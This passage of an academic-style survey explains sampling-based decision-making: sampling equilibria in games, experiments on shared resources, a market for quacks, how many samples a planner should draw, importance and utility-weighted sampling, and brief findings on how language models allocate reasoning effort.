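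A third trial can also keep a population in a bad convention. Suppose two people who meet earn 1 each if both follow convention A, 0.4 each if both follow B, and nothing if they differ. In a population where nearly everyone follows B, a newcomer who tries A twice and meets one follower of A averages 0.5, which beats 0.4, so A spreads. With three trials, a newcomer who meets one follower of A averages only 0.33, so B survives. Arigapudi and colleagues prove more generally that if nobody can switch away from an equilibrium without losing, it is stable once the number of trials reaches some threshold of at least two, and unstable below that threshold, except possibly at one trial.

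### Dominated actions in larger games

An action is *strictly dominated* if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. With two players, two actions and one trial, players never choose a strictly dominated action in equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein found that they can choose one when there are three actions. In their example, two people each own two books and decide how many to give away. Each values their own books at 1 and the other person's at 3, so giving nothing is always best for the giver.

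In one equilibrium, everyone gives nothing. In the other, 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both. The average payoff there is about 3.4, compared with 2 when nobody gives. Sethi showed that the equilibrium without gifts is unstable and the one with gifts is stable. In a simulation that began with 98% giving nothing, the population moved quickly to the equilibrium with gifts.

This happens because a newcomer tries both giving one book and giving two. If a small share ε of the population gives books, the newcomer has a chance of about ε in each of these trials of meeting a giver, which makes that option look best, so about 2ε of newcomers become givers. Adding a second way of giving has the same effect as adding a second trial, much as listing one long shot under several names gave it more chances to be sampled.

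Extra opponents can also take the place of extra trials. In Sethi's three-player prisoner's dilemma, players try each action once, but face two opponents in each trial. At the stable equilibrium, 71.8% of players defect and 28.2% cooperate, the same as when players try each action twice with one opponent per trial. The equations are identical because in both games, cooperating does better if players meet more cooperators when trying it than when trying defection.

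### Experiments with a shared resource

Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi (2015), in *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games*, tested the model on two earlier experiments about shared resources such as fisheries. In one, 230 students in groups of five chose an extraction level from 1 to 8 in each of ten rounds. The highest level was always best for the individual, but each student earned only 320 points if everyone in the group chose it and 757.5 if everyone chose the lowest.

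The table compares the students' choices with the stable equilibrium for one trial per action and with quantal response, whose λ is fitted to this experiment.

| Extraction level | Sampling prediction | Quantal response | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
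| 6 | 18.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 23.8% | 17.3% | 18.9% |

If players choose from small samples, dominated levels should be common because chance differences between trials easily hide their lower payoff. A student who chooses 7 instead of 8 earns 2.5 fewer points, while each unit that the rest of the group leaves in the resource adds 20. Level 7 therefore looks better than level 8 whenever the rest of the group happens to take at least one unit less in the trial of level 7 than in the trial of level 8.

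The second experiment had 56 participants in groups of eight. Each participant divided ten tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. In the Nash equilibrium, each puts eight tokens into the resource. Sampling predicts that 19.4% of choices will be eight, and 20.5% were. It predicts 21.9% for nine tokens, but participants chose nine only 13.2% of the time.

Cárdenas and colleagues favour sampling because it has no adjustable parameter, whereas quantal response has λ, whose best value is 0.09 in the student experiment and 18.2 in the other. With a single λ for both experiments, the total squared error is 0.0784 for quantal response and 0.0216 for sampling. This comparison is biased against quantal response because λ multiplies the payoffs and so depends on their units. In the Nash equilibrium, each player earns 320 in the student experiment and 0.66 in the other, which is more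 than enough to explain the 200-fold difference in λ. One-trial sampling uses only the order of the payoffs, so units don't affect it. If each experiment has its own λ, quantal response fits the student experiment much better than sampling does, and the other experiment slightly better.

The sampling model also describes how often a population chooses each action better than it describes what individuals do. In the model, each person settles on one action, but the students used an average of 5.4 of the eight levels over ten rounds, and fewer than 1% chose the maximum every time. The model fitted villagers who managed shared resources in daily life even less well. They chose the lowest level 12% of the time, about twice as often as the students. Cárdenas and colleagues attribute this to social preferences or norms of restraint.

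### The market for quacks

If only some people sample, others can profit from them. In Spiegler (2006), *The market for quacks*, healers set prices for a treatment, but patients recover with the same probability α whether they buy it or not. Rational patients would buy nothing, but Spiegler's patients reason from anecdotes, so some buy it.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose treatment costs nothing to provide, recovery is worth 1, and each patient hears one story about each of n quacks and one about someone who went untreated. Patients buy if the untreated person stayed ill and at least one quack's patient recovered. This happens with probability

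(1 − α) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ].

With α = 10% and ten quacks, 59% of patients buy. The effect doesn't require a rare outcome, since a quarter of patients buy with α = 50% and one quack. Under any rule that respects stochastic dominance, none of them would buy, because treatment offers the same chance of recovery at a higher price.

Spiegler found that patients' losses can rise and then fall as the number of quacks or the recovery rate increases, and the same happens in the simple version. A quack who charges nearly 1 sells only to patients who heard of a recovery with that quack and failures everywhere else, a share of α(1 − α)ⁿ. Price competition leaves each quack with an expected profit of this size, so patients lose nα(1 − α)ⁿ in total. With α = 10%, the loss is 0.09 with one quack, 0.35 with ten and 0.13 with 30. More quacks produce more misleading success stories, but they eventually also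 push prices down. In *Becoming a bad doctor*, Szech (2011) extended the model to doctors whose treatments differ in quality and found that all of them, however bad, earn positive profits.

### Populations with different sample sizes

Later work drops the assumption that everyone takes the same number of samples. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) studies buyers and sellers who can each insist on a better price or give way. If both insist, the deal fails and both get nothing. Standard models predict a convention in which one side always insists and the other always gives way. With sampling, the population can instead settle on a mix in which both sides often insist and many deals fail.

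This happens from almost any starting point only if many people take small samples, some take larger ones, and the gain from insisting is not close to half of what each side gets when both give way. People with larger samples notice rare behaviour more often, while those with small samples react more strongly to a single instance of it. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2024) develops the version in which people sample payoffs. In earlier experiments, participants who could see the exact current payoff of each action did settle on the one-sided convention. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber suggest testing groups in which each person sees only their own opponent's behaviour.

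Sample sizes can also depend on popularity. *Representative Sampling Equilibrium* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2022) considers people who learn from others' experience and so hear less about unpopular options. Suppose one phone is better than another by one standard deviation of a single user's report. With 30 reports split evenly between the phones, a buyer chooses the better one 99.7% of the time. If each phone's share of the reports matches its share of owners, the figure falls to 92.5%, because the worse phone gets only a few reports and their average can easily be too favourable.

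The same effect preserves cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player 1. With n observations in total, a normal approximation gives a cooperating share of 1 − Φ(c√n), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With c = ¼, this share is 16% for 16 observations and 2.3% for 64. It shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. If players instead sample both actions equally, cooperation disappears once nc² exceeds 8.

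Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, ask whether people who sample more would displace those who sample less. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone cooperator gets a negative payoff S, and a lone defector gets a lower payoff T. Suppose a share p of players cooperate, and a player tries each action once. The player then chooses to cooperate if they faced a cooperator when they tried cooperating, or if they faced a defector then but a cooperator when they tried defecting. This happens with probability p + p(1 − p), which is above p, so cooperation spreads from any small initial share of cooperators. With S = −1 and T = −2, expected-utility maximisers cooperate only if they think at least a quarter of the others will.

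In numerical calculations averaged over many starting beliefs, a population of one-trial players resisted invasion by two-trial players and by expected-utility maximisers throughout the range of payoffs studied, and one-trial players could invade a population of expected-utility maximisers over most of it. This advantage depends on the unusual assumption that a lone cooperator does better than a lone defector. In an ordinary stag hunt the lone defector does better, but Bairagya and Chakraborty argue that people would rather be cheated than gain a reputation as cheats.

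## Deciding how many samples to draw

When everyone in a population samples, extra trials can lower everyone's payoff. For a planner that acts alone, extra draws usually improve the choice, but each one takes time or effort. Vul and colleagues asked how many draws are worth that time or effort, because people often seem to decide after considering only one or a few possibilities.

### When one draw is enough

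In their basic model, an agent chooses between two options, one right and one wrong. It draws possible states of the world, checks which option would be right in each, and picks the one that is right more often. As long as right and wrong answers have fixed payoffs, this option also has the higher average, so the agent is a sampling planner with shared draws. It makes many such decisions in a row and tries to maximise

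reward rate = average reward per decision ÷ (time to act + time to sample).

The best number of draws depends on how long an action takes relative to one draw. If an action takes 10 times as long as a draw, ten draws double the time each decision takes.

Let a be the probability that the better option is right, and q the probability that most of the draws favour that option. An agent that follows the majority of its draws is then right with probability qa + (1 − q)(1 − a). With a single draw, q equals a. Vul and colleagues assume a is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Under this assumption, an agent that guesses is right 50% of the time, and an agent with unlimited draws is right 75% of the time. The first draw raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, two-thirds of the possible improvement.

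The table shows the results when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. One unit of time is the time one draw takes. The table omits even numbers of draws because the extra draw can only produce a tie.

| Draws | Right answers | Average reward | Reward per 1,000 units of time, ratio 5 | Reward per 1,000 units of time, ratio 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
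| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 56 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.40 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 43 | 17.1 |
| 11 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 29 | 14.9 |

Vul and colleagues report that one draw is best at ratios below 10. In an exact calculation, the best number of draws changes from one to three at a ratio of 9. They consider ratios near 10 realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and imagining one possibility may take a few tenths of a second, though they admit this is speculation.

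If wrong answers cost nothing, drawing samples is worth even less. Suppose an action and a draw each take one second, and each right answer pays a dollar. In 100 seconds, an agent could guess 100 times and expect to earn $50. With one draw per decision, it could make only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

With 4, 8, 16 or 32 options, one draw is still best over a wide range of resource use per draw. As each draw uses fewer resources, the best number of draws rises faster when there are more options, reaching 75 within the range tested. These calculations assume no penalty for wrong answers. With such a penalty, choosing among many options often has a negative expected reward, so the agent would do best to decide as rarely as possible.

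Agents can also stop early. If an agent plans five draws and the first three agree, the last two can't change its choice. Vul and colleagues tried two early-stopping rules, in which the agent stops either when one option leads by a set number of draws or when one option reaches a set total. When draws took little time, agents using either rule earned slightly more than agents with a fixed number of draws, but the average number of draws hardly changed.

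A reanalysis of 25 earlier studies tested whether people draw more samples when more is at stake. In these studies, people repeatedly predicted which of several outcomes would come next. Someone who draws once per prediction names each outcome about as often as it occurs, while someone who draws many times nearly always names the most likely one. The stakes were the expected difference in earnings between these two patterns, in US cents. The estimated number of draws tended to be higher when the stakes were higher, with a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

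The time-cost model doesn't predict this correlation. If every payoff is ten times larger, the reward rate is ten times larger for every number of draws, so the best number stays the same. The correlation makes more sense if thinking also has a fixed cost, such as effort. Part of it could also be an artefact, because both measures use the same outcome probabilities.

### Russian roulette

The case for so few draws assumes that all wrong answers are about equally bad. Vul and colleagues give Russian roulette as a counterexample, with one bullet in a revolver's six chambers. Pulling the trigger gives a small reward five times out of six and death otherwise. An agent that samples only one outcome will draw an empty chamber five times out of six and then pull the trigger.

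The rules for stopping early can make this worse. An agent that stops when one option leads by three draws pulls the trigger 99.2% of the time, because it counts how often each option turns out better and ignores by how much. If it instead took three draws and averaged the utilities, it would pull the trigger 58% of the time.

Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes states more often than their probabilities warrant. A planner that samples states in proportion to their probabilities can only draw more samples.

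### A budget that depends on the stakes

Suppose a planner takes a gamble unless a disaster appears in its sample, and one sampled disaster is enough to make it refuse. Let p be the probability of disaster, D the net expected loss from taking the gamble, and c the cost of a draw. With n draws, the planner misses the disaster with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total expected cost is

D × (1 − p)ⁿ + c × n.

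The k-th draw matters only if the first k − 1 draws missed the disaster and this one finds it. It is therefore worth

pD(1 − p)^(k−1),

and the budget should include it if this is more than c.

For Russian roulette, let survival be worth 1, let death cost 1,000 and let each draw cost 0.1. The net expected loss from playing is then

D = 1,000/6 − 5/6 ≈ 165.8.

The first draw is worth 27.6, the 31st is worth 0.116 and the 32nd is worth 0.097, so the best number is 31. With 31 draws, the planner plays in only 0.35% of runs and its total expected loss is about 3.7, compared with about 138 for a single draw.

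If even the first draw is worth less than c, the planner shouldn't sample at all. When the gain is small compared with the possible loss L, D is roughly pL and the first draw is worth about p²L. Sampling therefore pays only if p is above

p = √(c/L).

The next table keeps the gain at 1 and the cost of a draw at 0.1.

| Loss | Cut-off, √(c/L) | Best budget for a 1 in 6 danger | Best budget for a 1% danger | Best budget for a 0.1% danger |
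| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 44 | 229 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 57 | 459 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032% | 69 | 688 | 2,301 |

The best number of samples is highest for dangers whose probability is somewhat above the cut-off. With a loss of 1,000, it is 72 for a 3% danger, more than twice the number for a 1 in 6 danger, which takes fewer samples to find.

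This cut-off falls by a factor of ten whenever the loss becomes a hundred times larger, whereas Buffon's threshold is fixed. For a given loss, though, the planner behaves more like a threshold rule than a planner with a fixed budget does. Above the cut-off, its chance of missing a danger of probability p is roughly (cut-off ÷ p)², which is about 25% at twice the cut-off and about 1% at ten times the cut-off. The chance of finding a danger rises from 5% to 95% as the danger's probability increases a little over fourfold. With a fixed budget, the same rise requires a 58-fold increase in the danger's probability.

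The planner still doesn't maximise expected utility. At the cut-off, it accepts an expected loss of about √(cL), which is 10 when the loss is 1,000 and 316 when the loss is a million. Giving up 0.1 for one draw wouldn't help, because it would almost certainly miss the danger.

### The need to know the stakes in advance

To set its budget this way, the planner must know p and L before it samples. But if it can also use them to choose, it can multiply them and refuse the gamble without drawing any samples. The formula is more useful to a designer who must choose one budget for many similar decisions and has a rough idea of the dangers.

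An agent that relies on its own guesses can go badly wrong. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) points out that the value of a computation depends on the agent's prior probabilities. In its example, finding out whether an algorithm is good has little value to an agent that already thinks the algorithm is probably bad. Similarly, if a planner with a cut-off of 1% puts the danger of Russian roulette at 0.5% instead of 1 in 6, it pulls the trigger without drawing the sample that would have corrected its guess.

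The planner could estimate p by sampling, but then it has to decide how many samples to draw. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a regress of this kind, using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can first choose a method for deliberating about savings, but before that they can choose how to choose that method, and so on without end.

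The statistician Leonard Savage was already familiar with the problem. He noted, in a passage quoted in Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Lipman proves that the regress of deciding how to decide, if continued far enough, reaches a set of options that already includes every way of thinking further about those options. The agent can then choose the option that looks best to it. A theorist can therefore consistently model a limited agent as choosing its decision procedure optimally, but the proof doesn't tell a planner how many draws to take. Thorstad also doubts that such elaborate problems describe real agents, since each further level takes much more effort to think through and soon adds little.

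### Vast promises and unlimited thinking

If the sample budget rises with the stakes, Pascal's mugger has a new way to exploit the planner. The same formula applies to a rare gain if D is the net expected gain from accepting. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion. Suppose Pascal loses a millionth of a happy day with each draw. When the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, as he originally did, even one draw isn't worthwhile. The first draw becomes worthwhile when the promise is about 100 million times larger. If the mugger doubles this larger promise, Pascal's best budget is about 7 quadrillion draws, which would use up 7 billion happy days, although the wallet is worth only one.

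Each tenfold increase in the promise adds another 23 quadrillion draws. Pascal may become more sceptical as the promise grows, but the budget rises without limit if the promise grows faster than 1/p², as it can under Solomonoff induction in *Pascal's Mugging*. Capping the budget would prevent the endless thinking, but it would also bring back an effective threshold that ignores the stakes.

An agent that used its prior probabilities to make the choice as well as to set the budget would think much less. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that under the best possible stopping policy,

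average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of a computation.

The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain on average by learning the result before choosing. In Russian roulette, the agent would refuse to play without this information, so having it would let the agent collect the reward of 1 whenever the chamber is empty. The average gain is 5/6, which limits the agent to about eight draws on average when each draw subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the agent already knows that the odds are 1 in 6, it learns nothing new from simulations and needs none.

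In the mugging, knowing the outcome in advance is never worth more to Pascal than his wallet. If he would otherwise pay, knowing the outcome can only save him the wallet. If he would otherwise refuse, the offer must be worth less to him than the wallet, so knowing the outcome is too. If each draw costs a millionth of the wallet's value, he would therefore take at most a million draws on average, however large the promise. But once the promise is large enough, he also hands over the wallet.

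### Knowing when to stop

An agent can decide after each draw whether to continue, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision, assuming the agent uses its remaining computing as well as possible. If computing carries a penalty, the agent subtracts it from this value and should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive net value. Solving the equations that define these values is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

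Programs therefore often use a *myopic* rule, which assumes the agent will do at most one more computation. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule continues, the ideal policy does too. But the myopic rule can stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision.

This can happen when disasters are rare. Suppose an agent starts by treating every chance of disaster from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n safe draws, it estimates the chance at 1/(n + 2). If the gain is 1 and the possible loss is 1,000, it needs 1,000 safe draws before playing looks worthwhile. No single draw can change its initial decision to refuse, so the myopic rule stops immediately. This is sensible when each draw reduces the payoff by 0.1, but the rule would also stop if the reduction were tiny and a long search could be worthwhile. A sampling planner that uses only the average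 of its samples would play after one safe draw.

Tuisov also warns against choosing computations by how much information they provide. A computation can greatly reduce the agent's uncertainty with no chance of changing its decision, or it can settle a choice between options that are almost equally good.

### Spreading draws over many options

A planner with many options also has to decide how many of them to sample. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must divide C draws among the options before seeing any results. Each option has an unknown probability of success, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After seeing the results, the agent picks the option that looks most likely to succeed.

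If the agent draws equally often from each option it samples, one draw per option is best for totals of up to five draws. For a large total of C draws, it should sample about √C options and draw about √C times from each. With 100 draws, it does best by sampling ten options ten times each, which gives an 87% chance that the option it finally picks succeeds. Sampling 100 options once each gives about 67%, because many options succeed on their only draw and the agent can't tell them apart. Sampling two options 50 times each gives about 66%, because neither is likely to be very good.

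The best division depends on how common good options are. One draw per option is best up to a total of about ten draws when most options are poor, because the agent has to search more widely, but only up to about three when most are good. An uneven division can do slightly better, but drawing once per option when the total C is small, and spreading the draws over √C options when it is larger, loses at most about 10% of the reward in the cases tested.

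The effective threshold for rare outcomes therefore falls much more slowly than the total number of draws rises. With √C draws per option, the threshold is about 0.69/√C. A planner with 100 draws in total has a threshold of about 7%, and it needs 10,000 draws to reduce this to 0.7%. The square-root rule is best for finding frequent successes. If some options carry a small chance of disaster, ten draws of each will usually miss it, and the planner may prefer the options whose disasters did not appear in its sample.

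Other models give different numbers, but in them too the agent usually does best by ignoring most options. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), an agent divides its time among options whose evidence accumulates gradually. When its capacity is small, it should sample exactly five options, whatever its prior beliefs about their values. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) extends the question to sequences of decisions, in which each option leads to others. If good outcomes are common, the agent should consider two branches at each step and use the rest of its capacity to look further ahead. Considering many branches at each step is best only when capacity is low and good outcomes are scarce.

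### Whether language models think more when more is at stake

Language models that reason at length before answering face a similar problem, because they must divide a limited amount of text among several tasks. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one limit on reasoning length for each whole exam. Each question had a visible, randomly assigned value of 1 to 15 points.

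The point values made almost no difference to how much the models reasoned about each question. The correlation between a question's value and the amount of reasoning it received was 0.00 for five questions, 0.04 for ten and 0.11 for twenty. Position in the exam mattered more, with correlations of −0.17, −0.38 and −0.48, and the models put most of their effort into the early questions. When told to plan, they spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct more of it to valuable questions. Their reasoning isn't a set of independent draws, and a range of 1 to 15 points is weak evidence about vast stakes. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model will think longer when a mistake would matter more.

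In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on sets of six problems with the best score each model could have expected from a better division of its budget. They calculated this reference score from the model's own success rates when it worked on each problem separately. The reference score was higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and equal in the other. It relies on hindsight, since the models couldn't know their success rates in advance, just as a planner usually doesn't know p. But an equal split doesn't require that knowledge, and it still beat three of the six models when they worked without tools under a moderately tight limit.

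An agent can perform better when it decides what to compute next in a separate, explicit step. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent with this step outperformed matched versions without it on four benchmarks with three leading models. It also used more of its available budget, so part of the improvement may come from doing more work.

Deadlines also affect how many samples to draw, because even a good answer may be worthless if it is late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tests models on simulated laboratory tasks in which the system carries out a fallback action if the model misses the deadline. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrive on time can give the wrong result, because the most valuable answers may also take the longest. A planner that needs many draws to find a rare disaster has the same problem, since it is most likely to miss the deadline on the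 decisions that justify the most draws.

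## Drawing extreme outcomes more often

A planner that keeps missing rare disasters can take more draws, or it can take the same number but draw high-stakes outcomes more often, as Vul and colleagues suggested for Russian roulette. If it oversamples those outcomes, it has to correct for that, or its estimates will be wrong. Statisticians call the corrected method *importance sampling*.

### Sampling from a different distribution

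Let p(o) be the true probability of an outcome and q(o) the frequency with which the planner draws it. Since

Σ p(o) × u(o) = Σ q(o) × [p(o) ÷ q(o)] × u(o),

the planner can draw from q, multiply each utility by the weight p ÷ q and average the results. The average is unbiased as long as q gives some chance to every outcome that contributes to the sum.

Suppose the planner draws the long-shot ticket's win half the time instead of once in 10,000. Each sampled win has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so it counts as 200 instead of 1,000,000. Losses count as 0, and the average approaches 100, the ticket's true value. The standard deviation of a single draw falls from about 10,000 to 100, so the planner needs one ten-thousandth as many draws for the same accuracy.

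A badly chosen q makes the estimate worse. If the planner drew the win once in a million draws, each sampled win would count as 100 million, and the standard deviation would rise to about 100,000. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes a safeguard called defensive importance sampling, which limits the worst-case variance by mixing p into the sampling distribution. If half the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 2.

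### Choosing where to look

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask which q suits someone who can imagine only a few outcomes. Let Δ(o) be how much more utility one action yields than the other if o happens. Their *self-normalising* estimate divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of draws, so the planner needs to know only the relative sizes of the weights.

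With s draws, the variance of this estimate is approximately

(1 ÷ s) × Σ p(o)² × [Δ(o) − E]² ÷ q(o),

where E is the expected difference. If A stands for p × |Δ − E|, each outcome adds A² ÷ q to the sum. Drawing an outcome slightly more often reduces its term at the rate A² ÷ q². At the minimum this rate must be equal for all outcomes, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving draws from one to another. So q is proportional to A:

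q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δ(o) − E|.

An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus its squared bias. Lieder and colleagues minimise the variance because the squared bias shrinks faster as the number of samples, s, grows. This reasoning relies on s being large, but the theory is meant for small samples.

The formula also contains E, the very thing the planner wants to know. They replace it with zero, on the ground that an agent has no reason beforehand to expect either action to be better. The result is *utility-weighted sampling*:

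q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δ(o)|.

For a gamble with two outcomes, a planner using the exact formula always simulates each outcome half the time, while one using the simplified formula simulates the long-shot win about 95% of the time.

### Counting which action does better

With the simplified formula, each weight is proportional to 1 ÷ |Δ|, so every weighted difference is either +1 or −1. The planner can therefore skip the arithmetic and count how often each action does better across a few imagined outcomes. It picks the action with the higher count, or chooses at random if they tie.

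Let G be the sum of p × Δ over the outcomes where the first action does better, and L the sum of p × |Δ| over those where it does worse. One simulation favours the first action with probability

G ÷ (G + L).

The expected difference is G − L, so this probability is above one half exactly when the first action has the higher expected utility. As simulations accumulate, the first action's share of the votes approaches this probability, so the majority eventually goes to the action with the higher expected utility, unless the two are exactly tied.

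| Offer | G | L | One utility-weighted simulation favours accepting | One plain draw favours accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-shot ticket at a price of 5 | 100 | 5 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Same ticket at a price of 200 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Charity B instead of Charity A | 10 | 1 | 91% | 1 in 100 |
| Bostrom's mugger, promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days | 100 | 1 | 99% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

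With three simulations, the planner buys the ticket in 99.3% of runs when the price is 5. At a price of 200, the purchase rate falls from 33% with one simulation to 9% with 15.

A small sample protects a planner from long shots only if it draws outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, which also makes it miss unlikely disasters. If the planner draws extreme outcomes more often, a single simulation is enough to make it refuse Russian roulette, but also to make it hand its wallet to the mugger. It then has no effective probability threshold. If the win became a billion times less likely and the prize a billion times larger, the vote would stay almost the same.

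Expected utility with random error is now the explicit rule closest to what the planner does. Its preferences among Kosonen's options A, B and C no longer form a circle. With one simulation, it favours A over C 91% of the time, A over B 67% and C over B 53%, which matches their order by expected utility. Diluting her terrible gamble also has no effect, because the planner never simulates the numbers on which both options give the same outcome.

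Close decisions remain hard. If the ticket cost 99, one simulation would lead the planner to buy only 50.3% of the time, and the planner would need roughly 100,000 simulations to choose correctly in 95% of runs. Plain sampling would need hundreds of millions.

### The bias in the valuations

Self-normalising does much more harm when the planner needs the size of the difference. With one draw, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the utility difference in the imagined outcome. For the ticket at 5, this is usually 999,995, although the true expected gain is 95. With ten draws, all ten are wins in 61% of runs, and the estimate is still 999,995. With 100 draws, a typical sample contains five losses, and the estimate is about 90.

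The estimate is even worse when the planner values the ticket without comparing it to an alternative. Losing has a utility of zero, so the planner never simulates it and values the ticket at 1,000,000 however many draws it takes. Ordinary importance sampling would give exactly 100 from a single draw, but to calculate the weight, the planner would already need Σ p × u, which is the expected utility it is trying to estimate.

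Lieder and colleagues use the difference between pricing and choosing to explain a known inconsistency. People often put a higher price on a risky gamble than on a safe one of similar expected value, and then choose the safe one. For a 40% chance of $2 and an 80% chance of $1, their simulated people price the risky gamble higher 67% of the time, but choose the safe one 49% of the time. (The simulations add noise to the utilities, so outcomes worth zero do sometimes come up.)

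### Tests on people

If people estimate frequencies from samples of this kind, they should overestimate extreme events the most. *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* reports an early test by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths. They asked 100 online participants how many of 1,000 American adults had experienced each of a list of events in the previous year, from headaches to murder. Participants also rated how extreme each event was. Across 37 events, the rank correlation between extremity and relative overestimation was 0.53. In a later version that paid up to $2 for accuracy, it was 0.46.

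Extreme events also tend to be rare, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between extremity and frequency in the later version, so people may overestimate them only because they are rare. To separate the two explanations, Lieder and colleagues used an experiment by Madan and colleagues, in which participants chose repeatedly between doors. One door gave 40 points or nothing with equal probability, another took away 40 points or nothing with equal probability, a third always gave 20, and a fourth always took away 20. Afterwards participants said which outcome of each door came to mind first and how often it had occurred. Most recalled the extreme outcome first, and they overestimated its frequency, although it was as common as the zero. The model predicts both effects, but often predicts stronger effects than the experiment found.

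The model also predicts choices. The Technion prediction tournament, which tested competing models on the same gambles, supplied two sets of 60 problems that were not used in the fitting.

| Problems | Fitted simulations per choice | Correlation with people's choice rates | Mean squared error | Errors of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles with stated odds | 10 | 0.88 | 0.0266 | Prospect theory 0.0837; prospect theory with noise and rescaled payoffs 0.0116 |
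| Gambles learned from experience | 9 | 0.80 | 0.0120 | Simple reinforcement learning 0.0263; a sampling model that favours recent outcomes 0.0066 |

In the first row, utility-weighted sampling predicts much better than prospect theory mostly because that version of prospect theory has no noise. When noise is added, prospect theory predicts better than utility-weighted sampling.

The model's explanation of the Allais paradox also depends largely on noise. One lottery pays $2,500 with probability 33%, z dollars with probability 66% and otherwise nothing. The other pays $2,400 with probability 34% and otherwise z. Most people prefer the $2,400 lottery when z is 2,400 and the $2,500 lottery when z is 0, although the $2,500 lottery is worth $9 more on average in both cases. Without noise, 58% of the simulations for z = 2,400 favour the $2,500 lottery, contrary to most people's preference. With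 the fitted noise, which often hides a $100 advantage but almost never a $2,400 loss, the model chooses the $2,400 lottery 56% of the time. For z = 0, it favours the $2,500 lottery only slightly, choosing it 50.4% of the time.

The fitted values also vary widely, with the number of simulations ranging from one to ten between data sets. In one fit of the version that learns from experience, 64% of choices are random. Another fit implies that participants in the door experiment expected an average of 560 points, although the top prize was 40. The experiments support a memory bias towards extremes, but they don't determine the formula for q.

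### A rival formula for small samples

Nobandegani and colleagues (2018), in a paper with almost the same title, object that minimising the variance is optimal only with many draws. With one or two, the bias matters as well, so the best q should depend on how many draws the agent expects to take. Their formula simplifies to

q(o) ∝ p(o) × √(Δ(o)² + |Δ(o)| ÷ √s),

again with the expected difference set to zero. For large differences or many draws, the second term hardly matters and the formula approaches Lieder's. For small differences and few draws, it makes ordinary outcomes come up more often.

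In simulations with two draws, the formula reproduces the *fourfold pattern*, in which people gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses but play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. Lieder and colleagues need noisy utilities for this, because without noise their planner is equally likely to choose a gamble or its expected value. The rival formula also reproduces people's tendency to gamble for small gains but take a sure million over a 10% chance of ten million. These patterns persist even when the agent is wrong about its number of draws by a factor of 100 million. Nobandegani and colleagues predict, but didn't test, that people choosing between a gamble and its expected value will behave much the same after one simulation as after very many.

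Under this formula, whether the planner ignores long shots depends on the scale of the utilities. This is a serious problem because utility has no natural unit, so multiplying every utility by the same number shouldn't change a choice. For the ticket at 5, a planner that expects one draw simulates the win 95% of the time. If all the utilities are a million times smaller, it simulates the win 6% of the time and usually refuses the ticket. Lieder's formula doesn't have this problem, because a common factor cancels out.

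### Oversampling rare states without regard to stakes

Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, also conclude that an efficient agent oversamples rare states, but for a different reason. Their agent knows the probabilities but has to learn what a gamble pays in each state from noisy impressions. It has a limited number of impressions to divide among the states, and its internal scale can be fine for some payoffs only if it is coarse for others.

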